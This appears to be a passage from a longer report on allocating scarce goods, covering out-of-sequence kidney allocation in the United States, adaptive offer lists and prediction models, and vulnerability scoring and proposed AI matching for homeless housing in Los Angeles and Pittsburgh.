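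San Francisco changed the times of all 133 of its schools in 2021 and saved more than $5 million a year. Two of the MIT designers, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, also worked on that project. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* calls it the first such change in the United States driven by optimisation. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) attributes Boston's failure to people feeling excluded, and San Francisco's success to interactive tools that let principals, parents and officials explore different schedules.

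That is some evidence for giving people a say, but the two cities differed in other ways. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* says the tools were for policymakers, so it isn't clear how many ordinary parents used them. San Francisco's changes may also have been smaller. In a ten-school example based on the city, the old start times ranged from 8:00 to 9:30 and the earliest new one was 7:50, so no school could have opened more than 100 minutes earlier. California law also bars most high schools from starting before 8:30, so San Francisco had to change its timetable. Boston had no such requirement, so its parents could get the old timetable back by protesting.

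## Donated kidneys: skipping the list to save organs

Patients waiting for a kidney can't see the list that determines their turn. By 2024, the American organisations that distribute donated organs were skipping patients on that list in about one in five kidney transplants, and those patients seldom found out. The organisations said they did this to save organs that would otherwise spoil.

### How offers run down the list

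About 94,000 people in the United States are waiting for a kidney. When a donor dies, one of 55 non-profit organ procurement organisations recovers the organs and looks for recipients, using a list computed anew for each organ. *Out of Sequence Offers* (Ashlagi and Roth, 2026) explains that the list leaves out incompatible patients and those whose hospitals have said in advance that they would refuse such an organ. It ranks the rest mainly by waiting time, but children, people living nearby and patients whose antibodies rule out most kidneys get extra priority. The best kidneys go first to younger patients and others likely to live long after the transplant.

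The procurement organisation offers the kidney to the first patient on the list, but in practice the surgeons at her hospital decide. They may refuse because the donor was old, the kidney is the wrong size, or someone so near the top can expect a better one soon. The offer then passes to the next patient. According to *Predicting offer burden to optimize batch sizes in simultaneously expiring kidney offers*, a quarter of transplanted kidneys are offered to at least 73 candidates.

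Meanwhile, the kidney deteriorates. It can last up to 48 hours on a pump, but each hour in cold storage makes it less likely to work well. Delay also causes refusals. Ashlagi and Roth cite an analysis in which refusals because of time in cold storage rose substantially about four hours after removal from the donor. By then, offers of kidneys at risk of going unused had reached fewer than 17 hospitals on average.

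Suppose each hospital takes an hour to answer, the kidney is useless after 24 hours, and the first hospital that would accept it is thirtieth in line. If the procurement organisation follows the list, it throws the kidney away after 24 refusals. If it jumps to the thirtieth hospital after the sixth refusal, someone gets a transplant, and nobody loses anything because the 23 hospitals in between would all have refused. But if the twelfth hospital would have accepted, following the list would have placed the kidney in time, and jumping ahead takes it from that hospital's patient. After six refusals, the organisation can't know which situation it is in.

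### Open offers

Out-of-sequence allocation means departing from policy to give an organ to someone other than the next patient on the computed list. Procurement organisations usually do this through an open offer, in which they choose a hospital and let it give the organ to any of its patients. One phone call can replace dozens of separate offers, but there is no published rule for choosing the hospital or the patient.

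The New York Times' *Organ transplant system ‘in chaos’ as waiting lists are ignored* (2025) describes how this affected Marcus Edsall-Parr, a 15-year-old who had waited nearly ten years. In April 2024, he was first on the regular list for an exceptionally good kidney. The kidney had gone to a hospital in Illinois for a patient who needed several organs, but that operation did not go ahead. It had been outside the donor's body for ten hours, and Marcus's surgeon had offered to collect it himself. The procurement organisation instead made an open offer to the Illinois hospital, which gave the kidney to a man in his forties who was 3,557 places below Marcus and had waited less than six months.

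Out-of-sequence kidney transplants rose from 342 in 2020, or 2% of kidney transplants from deceased donors, to 2,927, or 16%, in 2023, according to Hooper Lundy's *New Study Finds Disparities in Out-of-sequence Distribution of Donated Kidneys* (2025), a law firm's summary of a national study. *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,595, or 22.6%, in 2024. The New York Times puts the figure for all organs that year at nearly 20%. The counts differ partly because staff sometimes typed their reason for skipping patients into a free-text box, which some researchers searched and others did not.

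Several pressures contributed to the rise. In 2020, regulators moved to grade procurement organisations and, from 2026, to replace the worst. The organisations responded by recovering more organs from older and sicker donors, whose organs are harder to place. But hospitals are accountable for how many patients survive the first year after surgery, so they have reason to refuse such organs. In 2021, a new rule replaced regional boundaries with a circle extending 250 nautical miles from the donor's hospital, which increased the number of offers for each kidney.

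Some organisations also set their own deadlines. Mid-America Transplant, in St. Louis, began requiring open offers once a kidney had been outside the body for 12 hours, then lowered the limit to eight and later to six. Its employees told the New York Times that even 12 hours was unnecessarily short, since the average kidney transplant happens after 20 hours. Its leaders said new rules on offering organs nationwide had left them less time.

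### Did skipping save kidneys?

Dorrie Dils, president of the association of organ procurement organisations, conceded that skipping patients departs from the list the public believes in, but said it showed "the desperation of making sure that organ gets transplanted into somebody". Other leaders said they skipped patients only for lower-quality organs that hospitals had repeatedly refused. Yet the New York Times found that 37% of the kidneys allocated outside the normal process in 2024 had above-average quality scores.

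The number of wasted kidneys rose as skipping became more common. AOPO's *The Reality of Kidney Nonuse* (2025) reports that 9,266 kidneys recovered by procurement organisations in 2024 were not transplanted, 83% more than five years earlier. OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)*, a page from the national transplant network, cites the parallel rise in response to the claim that skipping prevents waste.

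That is weak evidence against the rescue argument. If organisations recover more poor-quality kidneys, they will probably skip the list more often and waste more organs, even if every skip saves a kidney. Wood, VanDerwerken and colleagues (2024) examined two possible reasons why more kidneys went unused, which were that more were being recovered from less ideal donors and that acceptance was slower under the 2021 rule. Without the open offers, the waste might have been greater.

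The records can't settle the matter because they omit failed open offers, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them. Several former employees told the New York Times that they entered an open offer in the central system only if a hospital took the organ. If an organisation makes 100 open offers and 40 succeed, the data will show 40 out-of-sequence transplants and 60 unused kidneys, with no record of the attempts to place those 60.

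### Two kidneys from one donor

Most donors have two usable kidneys, so researchers can compare the two methods within the same donor. Yu and colleagues found 4,313 donors between 2020 and 2024 with one kidney given to a patient in list order and the other given out of sequence. The donor's age and medical history are the same for both kidneys, so they can't explain why the organisation skipped patients for only one.

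| | Placed in order | Placed out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's median position on the list | 9 | 462 |
| Recipients with private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Recipients with a college degree | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| Black recipients | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| Transplant before starting dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Median years on dialysis, for the others | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Median hours in cold storage | 19.4 | 24.1 |

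In 2020, organisations began skipping patients for these second kidneys at a median position of 393 on the list. In 2024 the median was only 28, and about ten hospitals had received an offer by that position. Only 15% of the second kidneys in 2024 went to the hospital that had taken the first, although that hospital had evidently been willing to use the donor's organs. Yu and colleagues argue that neither quality nor efficiency explains this pattern well.

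The comparison makes it harder to blame poor donor quality, but it doesn't show that following the list would have placed the second kidney. One patient's surgeons accepted a kidney from the donor, and the next willing patient might have been hundreds of places further down the list. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a hospital may not want to take the same risk twice. They also lacked data on injuries or unusual anatomy affecting only one kidney. About 58% of the out-of-sequence kidneys were right kidneys, which surgeons often find harder to transplant because the vein is shorter, so the pairs were not quite identical.

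The study also can't be used to estimate how many organs skipping saved, because it included only pairs in which both kidneys reached a patient. The extra time in cold storage doesn't prove that skipping caused delays. An organisation may have skipped patients because the second kidney had already been in storage for hours.

The differences between recipients also need careful interpretation. Because the list ranks people largely by waiting time, a kidney that goes 450 places further down will usually reach someone with fewer years on dialysis, even if every patient in between has refused it. People who join the list before they need dialysis also tend to be better off, so some of the gap in insurance and education may come from list position rather than favouritism. A comparison with kidneys that reached equally low positions in the proper order would help to separate these two causes. The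 gap is still troubling because the skipped patients never had the chance to refuse.

Recipients of the two kidneys survived about equally well. After adjustment, the estimated death rate was 16% lower for the out-of-sequence group, but the margin of error ran from 30% lower to 2% higher. Letting hospitals choose their own recipients therefore brought no clear medical benefit and did no clear harm to those who received the kidneys.

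### Families who found out from a newspaper

Patients seldom know where they are on a transplant list, and many of those whom procurement organisations skipped would never have known if reporters hadn't told their families. A New York Times investigation published in February 2025 found that over five years more than 1,200 people had died after getting close to the top of a list and being skipped. Skipping did not necessarily cause these deaths, because the patients' doctors might have refused the organs anyway.

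Corey Field was tenth in line for a liver when a procurement organisation skipped him in 2023, and he died two months later. His widow, Laura, did not think he had been entitled to the organ, but she thought he had deserved a fair shot at it. Marcus's mother, Kath Edsall, was glad that someone had used the kidney but angry that she didn't know the deciding factor. Marcus later received a worse kidney and still needed dialysis two days a week.

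Both women objected to the procedure as well as the result. They wanted the rule to apply to their relative, or a reason if it didn't. Their anger fits Zhou and Soman's licence experiments, in which people resented being overtaken in a queue they couldn't see.

The investigation also raised suspicions of favouritism. At least 16 hospitals had "hot lists" of patients to call when they received an open offer. One hospital said its list contained people who had agreed to accept lower-quality organs, which is a legitimate reason to keep one. But a patient who isn't on such a list can't tell it from a list of favourites. CU Anschutz quotes the researcher Jesse Schold, who worries that hospitals can give organs to "patients who we think are best" without a transparent policy for choosing them.

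### The federal response

The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the transplant network, began work on the problem in 2024. After the New York Times sent it a summary of the findings, the agency said procurement organisations should not be allowed to ignore the lists and ordered closer oversight. Previously, the network's review committee had closed more than 99.5% of cases without action.

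A federal provision about avoiding waste offered the procurement organisations a possible legal defence, but the health department advised that it gives authority to transplant hospitals, not to them. Hospitals can rely on it only if the organ would otherwise go to waste.

In August 2025, the transplant network issued a compliance notice, and the government launched a public dashboard that shows how often each organisation departs from the list. HRSA's *HHS Expands Oversight of Organ Transplant System with New Surveillance Tool* presents the dashboard as a way for patients and clinicians to tell whether the system is operating fairly. By January 2026, according to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026), the agency also had internal compliance reports for all 55 procurement organisations.

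Skipping had begun to decline before the dashboard appeared. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* gives the dashboard's figure for June 2025 as 15.2% of allocations across all organs, compared with 19% of transplants in 2024. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) describes a notable turning point after the August notice.

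The dashboard depends on reason codes that the procurement organisations enter themselves. OPTN (2025) reports that they had 30 days to enter them, and that an offer made by telephone might not be recorded. A fall in reported skipping could therefore reflect less skipping or less complete records.

### Unused kidneys and fewer donors

If skipping the list had been saving many kidneys, waste should have risen when skipping became less common. He and colleagues compared two years of data on kidneys from adult donors. Between those years, the share of transplants that were out of sequence fell from 20.2% to 16.8%, and waste also fell.

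| Year to the end of October | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kidneys recovered | 29,937 | 28,746 |
| Kidneys transplanted | 20,854 | 20,699 |
| Kidneys not used | 9,083 | 8,047 |
| Share transplanted | 69.7% | 72.0% |

The number of transplants fell by 155. If hospitals had used the same share of kidneys as in the first year, the smaller supply would have led to about 830 fewer transplants, but they used a larger share, which offset about 675 of that drop.

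This is encouraging for the enforcers, but it doesn't prove that skipping was useless. In October 2024, the network had removed the donor's race and hepatitis C status from the Kidney Donor Profile Index, a quality score on which lower is better. This changed which patients received the first offers. Most of the second year also came before the August notice.

Skipping declined only for the better kidneys. In the worst band, with scores from 86 to 100, the out-of-sequence share rose from 29.6% in the first year to 30.7% in the second. The figures therefore suggest that organisations could skip fewer patients for good kidneys without wasting more of those kidneys. They can't show what would happen if organisations stopped skipping patients for the worst kidneys, where the rescue argument is most plausible.

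The fall in donations needs a separate explanation. Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* reports that the number of deceased kidney donors fell 4%, from 15,937 in 2024 to 15,274 in 2025, the first decline in more than a decade. HealthDay (2026) reports that total kidney transplants fell by only 116. Donations from living people rose by 102, so transplants from deceased donors must have fallen by about 218, or roughly 1%, a smaller drop than in the number of donors.

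Kidney recoveries started to decline in June, four months after the investigation of skipped patients and at the same time as a Senate investigation of safety failures. That summer, there were also reports of staff removing organs from people who still showed signs of life. Thousands of people took their names off donor registries. The timing suggests that these reports contributed more to the decline than the skipping scandal or the crackdown on it, although the scandal may have weakened people's trust beforehand.

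Transplants of all organs rose in 2025, from 48,150 to just over 49,000 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But according to *Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine* (Neergaard, October 2026), about one in five donated organs still went unused, usually because nobody found a recipient in time.

### A list that changes as information arrives

Ashlagi and Roth, who study market design at Stanford, argue that part of the problem is the fixed list. The computer ranks patients using what is known before surgeons remove the kidney. If a biopsy then shows that a young donor's kidney is in poor condition, the organisation must still offer it to the young patients who have priority for good ones. Their surgeons refuse it one after another, and the kidney spends longer in cold storage.

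One proposal is to compute a new order after each refusal. The next offer would go to whoever ranked highest given everything known by then, including the biopsy, the hours in cold storage and the reasons for earlier refusals. Nobody would be skipped, because the old order would no longer apply.

Hospitals often turn down a kidney for several patients at once, which suggests that something is wrong with the organ, whereas a refusal for one patient may mean only that the kidney doesn't suit her. In the analysis that Ashlagi and Roth cite, 28% of kidneys went unused overall. The share was 35% when one hospital had refused the kidney for several patients before recovery, and 88% when five hospitals had. It was only 12% after one single-patient refusal, perhaps because surgeons consider a particular patient only once they think the kidney is usable.

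Ashlagi and Roth want the new list to weigh equity as well as how likely a hospital is to accept a kidney. It would still avoid offering a kidney at risk to a series of hospitals that will almost certainly refuse it. They suggest giving older patients extra priority for kidneys of marginal quality, since an older person may reasonably prefer such a kidney now to a better one in several years.

Organisations could also offer a kidney to several hospitals at once and give it to the highest-ranked patient whose surgeons accept. Britain does this with all its transplant centres once a kidney has been refused a few times for reasons to do with the organ. But Britain has 12 centres and the United States has more than 200, so American organisations would have to make such offers to batches of hospitals. With larger batches, they would find a willing hospital sooner, but more surgeons would spend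 time assessing a kidney that went to someone else.

### Predicting which kidneys will go unused

An adaptive list requires an early estimate of which kidneys are at risk of going unused. In *Machine Learning Predictions for Assessing Hard-to-Place Deceased Donor Kidneys*, Guan, Studnia and colleagues (2026) trained models to estimate the chance that none of a donor's recovered kidneys would be used. They trained the models on 19,695 donors from January 2022 to June 2023 and tested them on 6,090 donors from the following six months. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, performed best.

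The researchers gave the model only the information available at particular times, such as clamping, when surgeons cut off the donor's blood supply and the kidneys' cold time begins. As with the triage models, the score in the table is how often the model rates a donor whose kidneys went unused as higher risk than one with a transplanted kidney.

| Time | Information added to the donor's history | Score |
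|---|---|---|
| Before any offers | None | 0.87 |
| At clamping | Refusals so far | 0.90 |
| Three hours later | Biopsy, but no refusals | 0.88 |
| Three hours later | Biopsy and refusals | 0.91 |
| Six hours later | Biopsy and further refusals | 0.92 |

Refusals were therefore more useful at clamping than a biopsy was three hours later, when it may be too late to start looking elsewhere. This is the model's main practical advantage.

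The model's yes-or-no predictions at clamping were right about 82% of the time, not the 90% that its score of 0.90 might suggest. Always predicting "used" would have been right 77% of the time, because 77% of the test donors had at least one kidney transplanted. The model is better at ranking kidneys by risk than at predicting which ones will be wasted.

Guan and colleagues also used it to assess current practice. At clamping, the average predicted risk was 0.22 for donors whose kidneys were all placed in list order, 0.40 for those with at least one kidney placed out of sequence, and 0.72 for those whose kidneys went unused. Organisations therefore tended to skip patients for harder-to-place kidneys, which partly supports their defence. But kidneys placed out of sequence often had a much lower predicted risk than unused ones, and kidneys with similar risks were often placed in list order.

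An inspector could use such scores to pick out low-risk kidneys that went out of sequence. The score wouldn't prove misconduct, because the model can't show what would have happened if the organisation had followed the list. The model was also trained on data from years when skipping was common. A kidney used only because of an open offer counts as used in that data, so the model may underestimate the risk for similar kidneys.

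Once hospitals know that group refusals send a kidney down a faster route, a hospital might refuse one on behalf of its top patients in the hope of getting it for a patient lower on the list. Refusals may also reflect American caution more than the condition of the kidney. Guan and colleagues note that French hospitals successfully transplant many kidneys of the kind that American hospitals discard.

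### Why the government rejected a fast-track rule

The transplant network's kidney committee had been drafting a simpler national rule that would have allowed a faster route for kidneys that met certain criteria, including more than six hours in cold storage when accepted. In a July 2025 letter, HRSA (2025) objected that this rule "would not be auditable".

Nobody could establish how long a kidney had been in cold storage when an organisation first offered it out of sequence, because later entries in the time record overwrote earlier ones. An organisation could claim that a kidney had passed the six-hour mark when it hadn't, and no inspector could check. HRSA warned that the rule might make existing violations worse by giving organisations an official route for them.

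The agency also objected that hospitals might list every patient as eligible for fast-track kidneys, which would defeat the purpose of identifying those who wanted them. It added that the committee had concentrated on reducing waste without establishing which patients do well with such kidneys. Still, HRSA accepted that the rule could replace open offers to hospitals with offers to individual patients.

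OPTN (2026) describes revised ideas that the network's board discussed in January 2026. Several hospitals could consider a hard-to-place kidney at the same time, but it would go to the highest-ranked patient on the original list whose surgeons had accepted it. Every valid offer would be electronic, carry a time stamp and name a particular patient. These were still concepts that had yet to go through legal review and public comment.

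The audit objection applies equally to an adaptive list. If the order depends on the latest refusal and the hours a kidney has spent in cold storage, an inspector needs a reliable record of both to reconstruct whose turn it was. Ashlagi and Roth complain that the data don't show when organisations make their main offers and leave out open offers that nobody accepts.

### Does an adaptive list make the allocation fairer?

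The moral case for skipping the list depends on how it affects everyone in the queue. *Fixing a Mismatch*, which argues for matching donors and recipients by age, says out-of-sequence allocation "makes moral sense" if organisations use it properly, because it saves organs and shortens waits. Ashlagi and Roth add that wasting kidneys is itself unfair to future patients, who will have to join a longer list.

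Skipping a patient doesn't always harm them. *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions* examines cases in which hospitals pass over their own higher-ranked patients, and tests whether surgeons do this when those patients would be better off waiting for a better kidney. But that reason depends on the particular patient's interests, and when a kidney is openly offered to another hospital, the skipped patient's surgeons have no chance to consider them.

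Critics mainly object that nobody agreed to the exceptions. Patients accepted a system with a published order, and procurement organisations replaced it with private judgements. Even if those judgements saved kidneys, the skipped patients had no say, no explanation and no way to appeal. Joel Adler, one of Yu's co-authors, says in *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (Yu, 2026) that there is little debate about the need for some kind of rescue route. People mainly disagree about who should control it and how.

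An adaptive list would answer much of this criticism. The public could debate the rule before it applied to anyone, and staff could no longer send a kidney to a favoured hospital for convenience. Procedural fairness would improve even if every kidney went to the same person as before. Marcus would probably have received the kidney he lost, because it was in excellent condition and nothing suggested that he was likely to refuse it.

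But the claim that nobody is skipped depends partly on how skipping is defined. Suppose a patient is tenth on the first list but drops to 200th when the list is reordered after a bad biopsy of the kidney. Giving the kidney to the eleventh patient without offering it to her first violates the present rules, but under an adaptive list it would be the correct next offer, even though she loses the same opportunity. The number of overtakings that the rule doesn't explain would fall to zero, and so would the dashboard's figure. Whether she has a legitimate complaint depends on why she moved down.

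If she moved down because she had said she would rather wait for a better kidney, the new order respects her choice. If she moved down because her hospital usually refuses such kidneys, she may never have known about that policy, let alone agreed to it. Neergaard reports a study in which the speed of getting a kidney already varied about sixteenfold between hospitals. A list that favoured patients whose offers are likely to be accepted could widen that gap, and if the hospitals that accept more kidneys have better-insured patients, it could also make today's inequalities official policy.

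Ashlagi and Roth want public data on hospitals' performance and waiting times so that patients can choose a hospital that suits them. This would help some patients a great deal. Katherine Screws, the Arizona woman in Neergaard's article, had waited years for an intestine when a procurement organisation showed her how differently hospitals respond to organ offers. She flew across the country to join another hospital's list and had a transplant within weeks. Patients who can't afford to travel, or are too ill to, would have the same information but still depend on the nearest hospital's willingness to accept organs.

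## Housing for homeless people: ranking by a vulnerability score

For about a decade, Los Angeles prioritised homeless people for housing mainly by a vulnerability score, based on the problems they reported to a case manager. Someone with a slightly lower score could wait for years while newcomers with higher scores moved into flats. The American kidney list, by contrast, gives most weight to how long patients have waited.

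In January 2024, about 75,000 people were homeless in Los Angeles. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system had 22,266 units of permanent housing and that people were already living in most of them.

### From answers to a place in line

Coordinated entry is a single process through which a region assesses homeless people and refers them to housing, instead of each charity keeping its own list. Before such systems existed, who got help was largely arbitrary, according to Vox's *Homeless people in the US aren't getting the services they need* (2024). Since 2012, the federal housing department has required regions that take its money to assess everyone in a standard way and give priority to the most vulnerable.

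Los Angeles began using the VI-SPDAT survey to rank homeless people for housing in 2013. A case manager reads out 35 questions about the person's housing history, risks, daily life and health. The Markup's *How We Investigated L.A.'s Homelessness Scoring System*, published with the news organisation's 2023 investigation, explains that the answers are scored on sixteen components worth one point each. For example, people get one point for risk of harm if they say they have been attacked since becoming homeless, or have threatened or tried to harm themselves or anyone else in the past year, or both. Adults aged 60 or over get an extra point, so the total runs from 0 to 17.

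A score of 8 or more put an adult in line for permanent supportive housing, which combines an affordable home with continuing help from a case manager. When a flat came free, local staff called matchers looked for a high scorer who met the building's rules. For instance, some funders accept only veterans or people with HIV.

People with higher scores were matched with homes more often. In data that The Markup obtained, over 33% of adults with a score of 17 were waiting to move into a home that staff had found for them, compared with fewer than 9% of those with a score of 11. These figures show each person's status on one date, so they don't show how many people eventually got a home.

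A low scorer can wait indefinitely under this rule. Suppose that each month ten flats come free and twelve people with scores above 12 join the list. The number of people ahead of a man with a score of 9 then grows by two every month. If flats were assigned in order of arrival, he would eventually get one, because newcomers would join behind him. More years on the street can't keep raising his score, since each component is worth at most one point. Taking the survey again will help only if he has new troubles to report.

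### Who scored high, and who was at risk

The Markup analysed almost 140,000 assessments of adults and young people between 2016 and 2022. Among adults, 32% of white people scored in the highest band, compared with 28% of Latino people and 26% of Black people. The gaps were slightly smaller after adjustment for age, sex, veteran status, area and year. Black adults scored lower on every component. The largest difference was in substance use, for which 35% of white adults and 24% of Black adults got a point.

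A group's lower average score may reflect bias or a lower actual risk, so researchers have to compare the scores with what happened to people afterwards. A team from the University of Southern California and UCLA did this in *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement*. With a board made up largely of people who had been homeless or who worked in homelessness services, the team defined vulnerability as the risk of adverse events such as jail, hospitalisation, a psychiatric hold or death. They then looked for these events in county records.

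The survey was "not much more accurate than a random guess" at predicting them. Black and Latino people also tended to get lower scores than white people even when they were more likely to suffer such an event. This is much stronger evidence of bias than the difference in average scores, although jail records partly reflect whom the police arrest.

It is less clear whether the biased scores led to biased housing placements. The Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA), which ran the system, told The Markup that the effect on scores had not carried over into placements. Johnston and colleagues cite an earlier official committee's finding that Black people received supportive housing at equal or higher rates than other groups but returned to homelessness much more often. The Markup's data had too many gaps to settle the question.

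The university team produced a revised survey with 19 questions and new weights. The revision improved a measure of accuracy by 11% and reduced the measured bias from 5.9% to 0.7% for Black people and from 3.2% to 0.2% for Latino people. The team advised Los Angeles to give priority to people with higher scores but not to exclude anyone for scoring below a cutoff. It also warned that a fair assessment of vulnerability doesn't guarantee a fair allocation of homes.

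### What people say about being scored

The interview asks people to describe the worst parts of their lives to someone they may have just met. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which used the same survey until 2020, former clients said in focus groups that they worried the 45-minute interview could re-traumatise people.

In 2020, CESTTRR asked 45 service providers in Los Angeles about the vulnerability survey. Only 13% thought it worked very well for white clients, and 6% thought so for Black clients. Over two-thirds said the sensitivity of the questions was a serious challenge, 52% said the same of clients' trust, and about a quarter said the same of staff's trust in the survey.

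Distrust can affect someone's rank. A woman who denies using drugs because she fears the police misses a point that a more trusting person would get. The revised survey therefore includes a statement that certain answers "will not result in punishment". Case managers are also told not to conduct it at a first meeting, and to offer a break after difficult questions. In a pilot with 49 clients and 18 case managers, clients were comfortable with the new wording and case managers liked the shorter form. The pilot was small, and comfort with the questions doesn't mean clients considered the resulting order fair.

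Other people learn which answers raise their score. Three of the 13 Los Angeles policymakers whom Johnston and colleagues interviewed said that scores were inflated, and one spoke of "fluffed up" answers. Clients may know that a high score leads to housing, and case managers want their clients housed. The Markup found a jump in the number of people between scores of seven and eight, where the recommendation for supportive housing begins. Inflated scores may explain the jump, though The Markup did not investigate the cause.

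An honest applicant with an inexperienced case manager may therefore lose out, both because she reports fewer problems than others do and because nobody tells her that this affects her score.

### Los Angeles after the investigation

The city council responded to The Markup's investigation by unanimously calling for a plan to make the scoring fairer. A year later, LAHSA had missed its deadline for the plan but had made some changes, The Markup reported. Anyone scoring 8 or more could now get priority, depending on other factors, whereas previously the highest scorers had come first. LAHSA also began to favour people already in housing programmes or with the documents they needed to move in.

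This helped the man with a score of 9, because people with higher scores no longer automatically went ahead of him. But it added no flats, so someone with a score of 16 became less certain of getting one. Favouring people whose papers are in order probably fills flats faster, which improves measured efficiency. It also puts people who have lost their identity cards further back in the queue, for a reason that has little to do with need.

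By April 2026, the 19-question survey, called the Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool, had replaced the old one for adults (LA County HSH, *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training*, 2026). The organisations that run the system were changing too. LAHSA gave up its federal roles in September (Schrank, *LA regional homeless authority bows out of federal roles*, 2026). In October, members of the regional homelessness body voted to put the county in charge of the data (MyNewsLA, *LA Region Homeless Entity Awards LA County as Data Lead*, 2026).

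The next day, the mayor's office announced a tentative agreement that would let the city run placement into the supportive housing it funds, according to Newsroom America. If the city and county use different rules, two people with the same score could have different chances of being housed, depending on which flats they are in line for.

The old survey's developers announced in 2020 that they would phase it out, but Santa Clara County, also in California, still lists versions updated in June 2025 among Bitfocus' *Forms & Manuals*.

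### A predictive tool in Pittsburgh

In August 2020, Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, replaced the survey with the Allegheny Housing Assessment. It uses three trained models, which each estimate the chance of one outcome in the next year: going to jail, being hospitalized for mental illness or addiction, or visiting an emergency department at least four times. The two medical models count only care paid for by Medicaid. All three use county records, such as those of courts, hospitals and child welfare services, so the person doesn't have to answer questions. The county combines the results into a score from 1 to 10.

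Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, studied 6,542 assessments of single adults from before and after the new tool replaced the survey. They also calculated the scores that the new tool would have given people who had taken the survey. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.22, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship, so changing the tool also changed who had priority.

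| | Black clients | White clients |
|---|---|---|
| Average survey score before the change | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Average new score for the same period | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Enrolled with a housing provider, before | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| Enrolled with a housing provider, after | 19.5% | 23.3% |

The new tool removed the racial gap in scores, but white clients were still more likely to be enrolled with a provider, which gives someone access to help but doesn't guarantee a home. Cheng and colleagues found no evidence that the new tool had reduced the racial gap in enrolment. The pandemic began shortly before the tool was introduced, which makes any comparison of enrolment before and after the change less certain.

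Part of the explanation is the county's fallback for people with too few records, such as those who have just moved there. Staff give them a second assessment using some questions from the old survey, and the county uses whichever score is higher, so the second assessment can raise someone's priority but never lower it. Staff gave it to 24% of white clients and 12% of Black clients, largely because white clients had fewer records. Among those who took it, 30% of white clients and 15% of Black clients enrolled with a provider. Only 399 people took it, so these figures are imprecise.

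The fallback makes sense because the model uses past hospital visits and court cases, so it can't easily distinguish a woman who fled to Pittsburgh last month from someone who is coping well. But the county might have treated people more consistently by letting everyone take both assessments.

Eligibility rules also mattered. White clients were more likely to have a disability or to count as chronically homeless, either of which can make someone eligible for housing programmes whatever their score. Among clients ranked only by the new tool, Black and white people enrolled at similar rates.

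With the predictor, people avoid a painful interview but lose the chance to explain their situation, which Thibaut and Walker called process control. Cheng and colleagues studied enrolment and did not ask clients whether they preferred the predictor or the interview.

### The most vulnerable or those who would gain most

Both the survey and the Allegheny tool try to identify the people in most danger. Neither estimates how much a home would help them.

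Suppose Frank has an 80% chance of a serious crisis in the next year if he stays on the street and a 70% chance if he gets a flat. For Grace, the figures are 40% and 10%. Frank is in greater danger, so a rule based on need gives him the flat. A rule based on expected benefit gives it to Grace, because it reduces her risk by 30 percentage points and his by only 10. With ten flats and many people like Frank and Grace, the first rule would prevent one crisis and the second would prevent three.

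The benefit rule does better on measured efficiency, but it leaves Frank on the street because he is so badly off that a flat alone can't do much for him. The calculation is also based only on the help currently available. If the building had a nurse, a flat might reduce his risk to 30%, and then he would come first under both rules.

Estimating benefit is harder than estimating danger, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without a home. A model has to learn from records of people whom staff housed or turned away in the past. One of the Los Angeles policymakers worried that if Latino and Asian people had received little help before, a model trained on those records would continue to give them "the short end of the stick".

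How an office presents the figures can also influence which rule people prefer. In *Just Resource Allocation?* (2022), Kube, Das and colleagues asked non-experts, recruited online, which homeless households should get scarce housing assistance. When participants saw numbers for vulnerability or outcomes, each was very consistent in favouring either the more vulnerable household or the one that would benefit more. But seeing predicted outcomes beforehand shifted people's preference from vulnerability to benefit about a third of the time.

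Showing risk predictions alongside descriptions of the households instead widened the disagreement between people who already favoured the vulnerable and people who favoured good outcomes. The first group chose the more vulnerable household more often, and the second chose it less often.

The participants weren't caseworkers and had no clients to face afterwards, so professionals may be harder to sway. Still, an agency that shows staff predicted outcomes may be changing their priorities without having decided to. It would be better to choose openly between need and benefit, then show staff the figures that fit that choice.

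### Thirteen policymakers on AI matching

Johnston and colleagues showed the Los Angeles policymakers a system designed to maximise benefit. It estimates how likely each person is to leave homelessness with each kind of help, then puts them in a queue for permanent supportive housing, short-term help with rent, or services without housing. People in each queue get help in the order they joined.

The designers estimated from historical data that the system would have helped about 300 more people leave homelessness, an increase of 2%. They also offered two versions that were fairer between racial groups. One gave supportive housing to each group at the same rate, and the other made the groups equally likely to leave homelessness. A system can seldom do both. If Black residents return to the street more often after getting a home, as the Los Angeles committee found, housing each group at the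 same rate will leave them with worse outcomes. The policymakers did not agree on which version was better.

After the interviews, 12 of the 13 interviewees had a positive or mixed view of using AI for matching. Most wanted a human to stay involved, partly because staff know things the database leaves out. The database may list a disability, for example, but not whether the person has a prosthetic leg or schizophrenia. Several interviewees distrusted the data, which one called "horrible". If the records are that poor, the estimated gain of 300 people is very uncertain. The estimate is also based on staff following every recommendation.

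Human discretion has its own problems. One policymaker said that when a politician called about a particular person, staff had to house that person regardless of the score. Other applicants would be overtaken without explanation and have no way to discover it.

Since each queue runs in arrival order, the AI system could show people their place in it and perhaps estimate their wait. The policymakers disagreed about whether it should, and some were torn. One thought telling people was dangerous because the system is so complex, but said that anyone homeless would want to know. Others feared that a wrong estimate would destroy clients' trust, or that people would give up if they learned the wait was ten years. One thought clients might stop seeing their mental health worker if they believed they were about to get a home.

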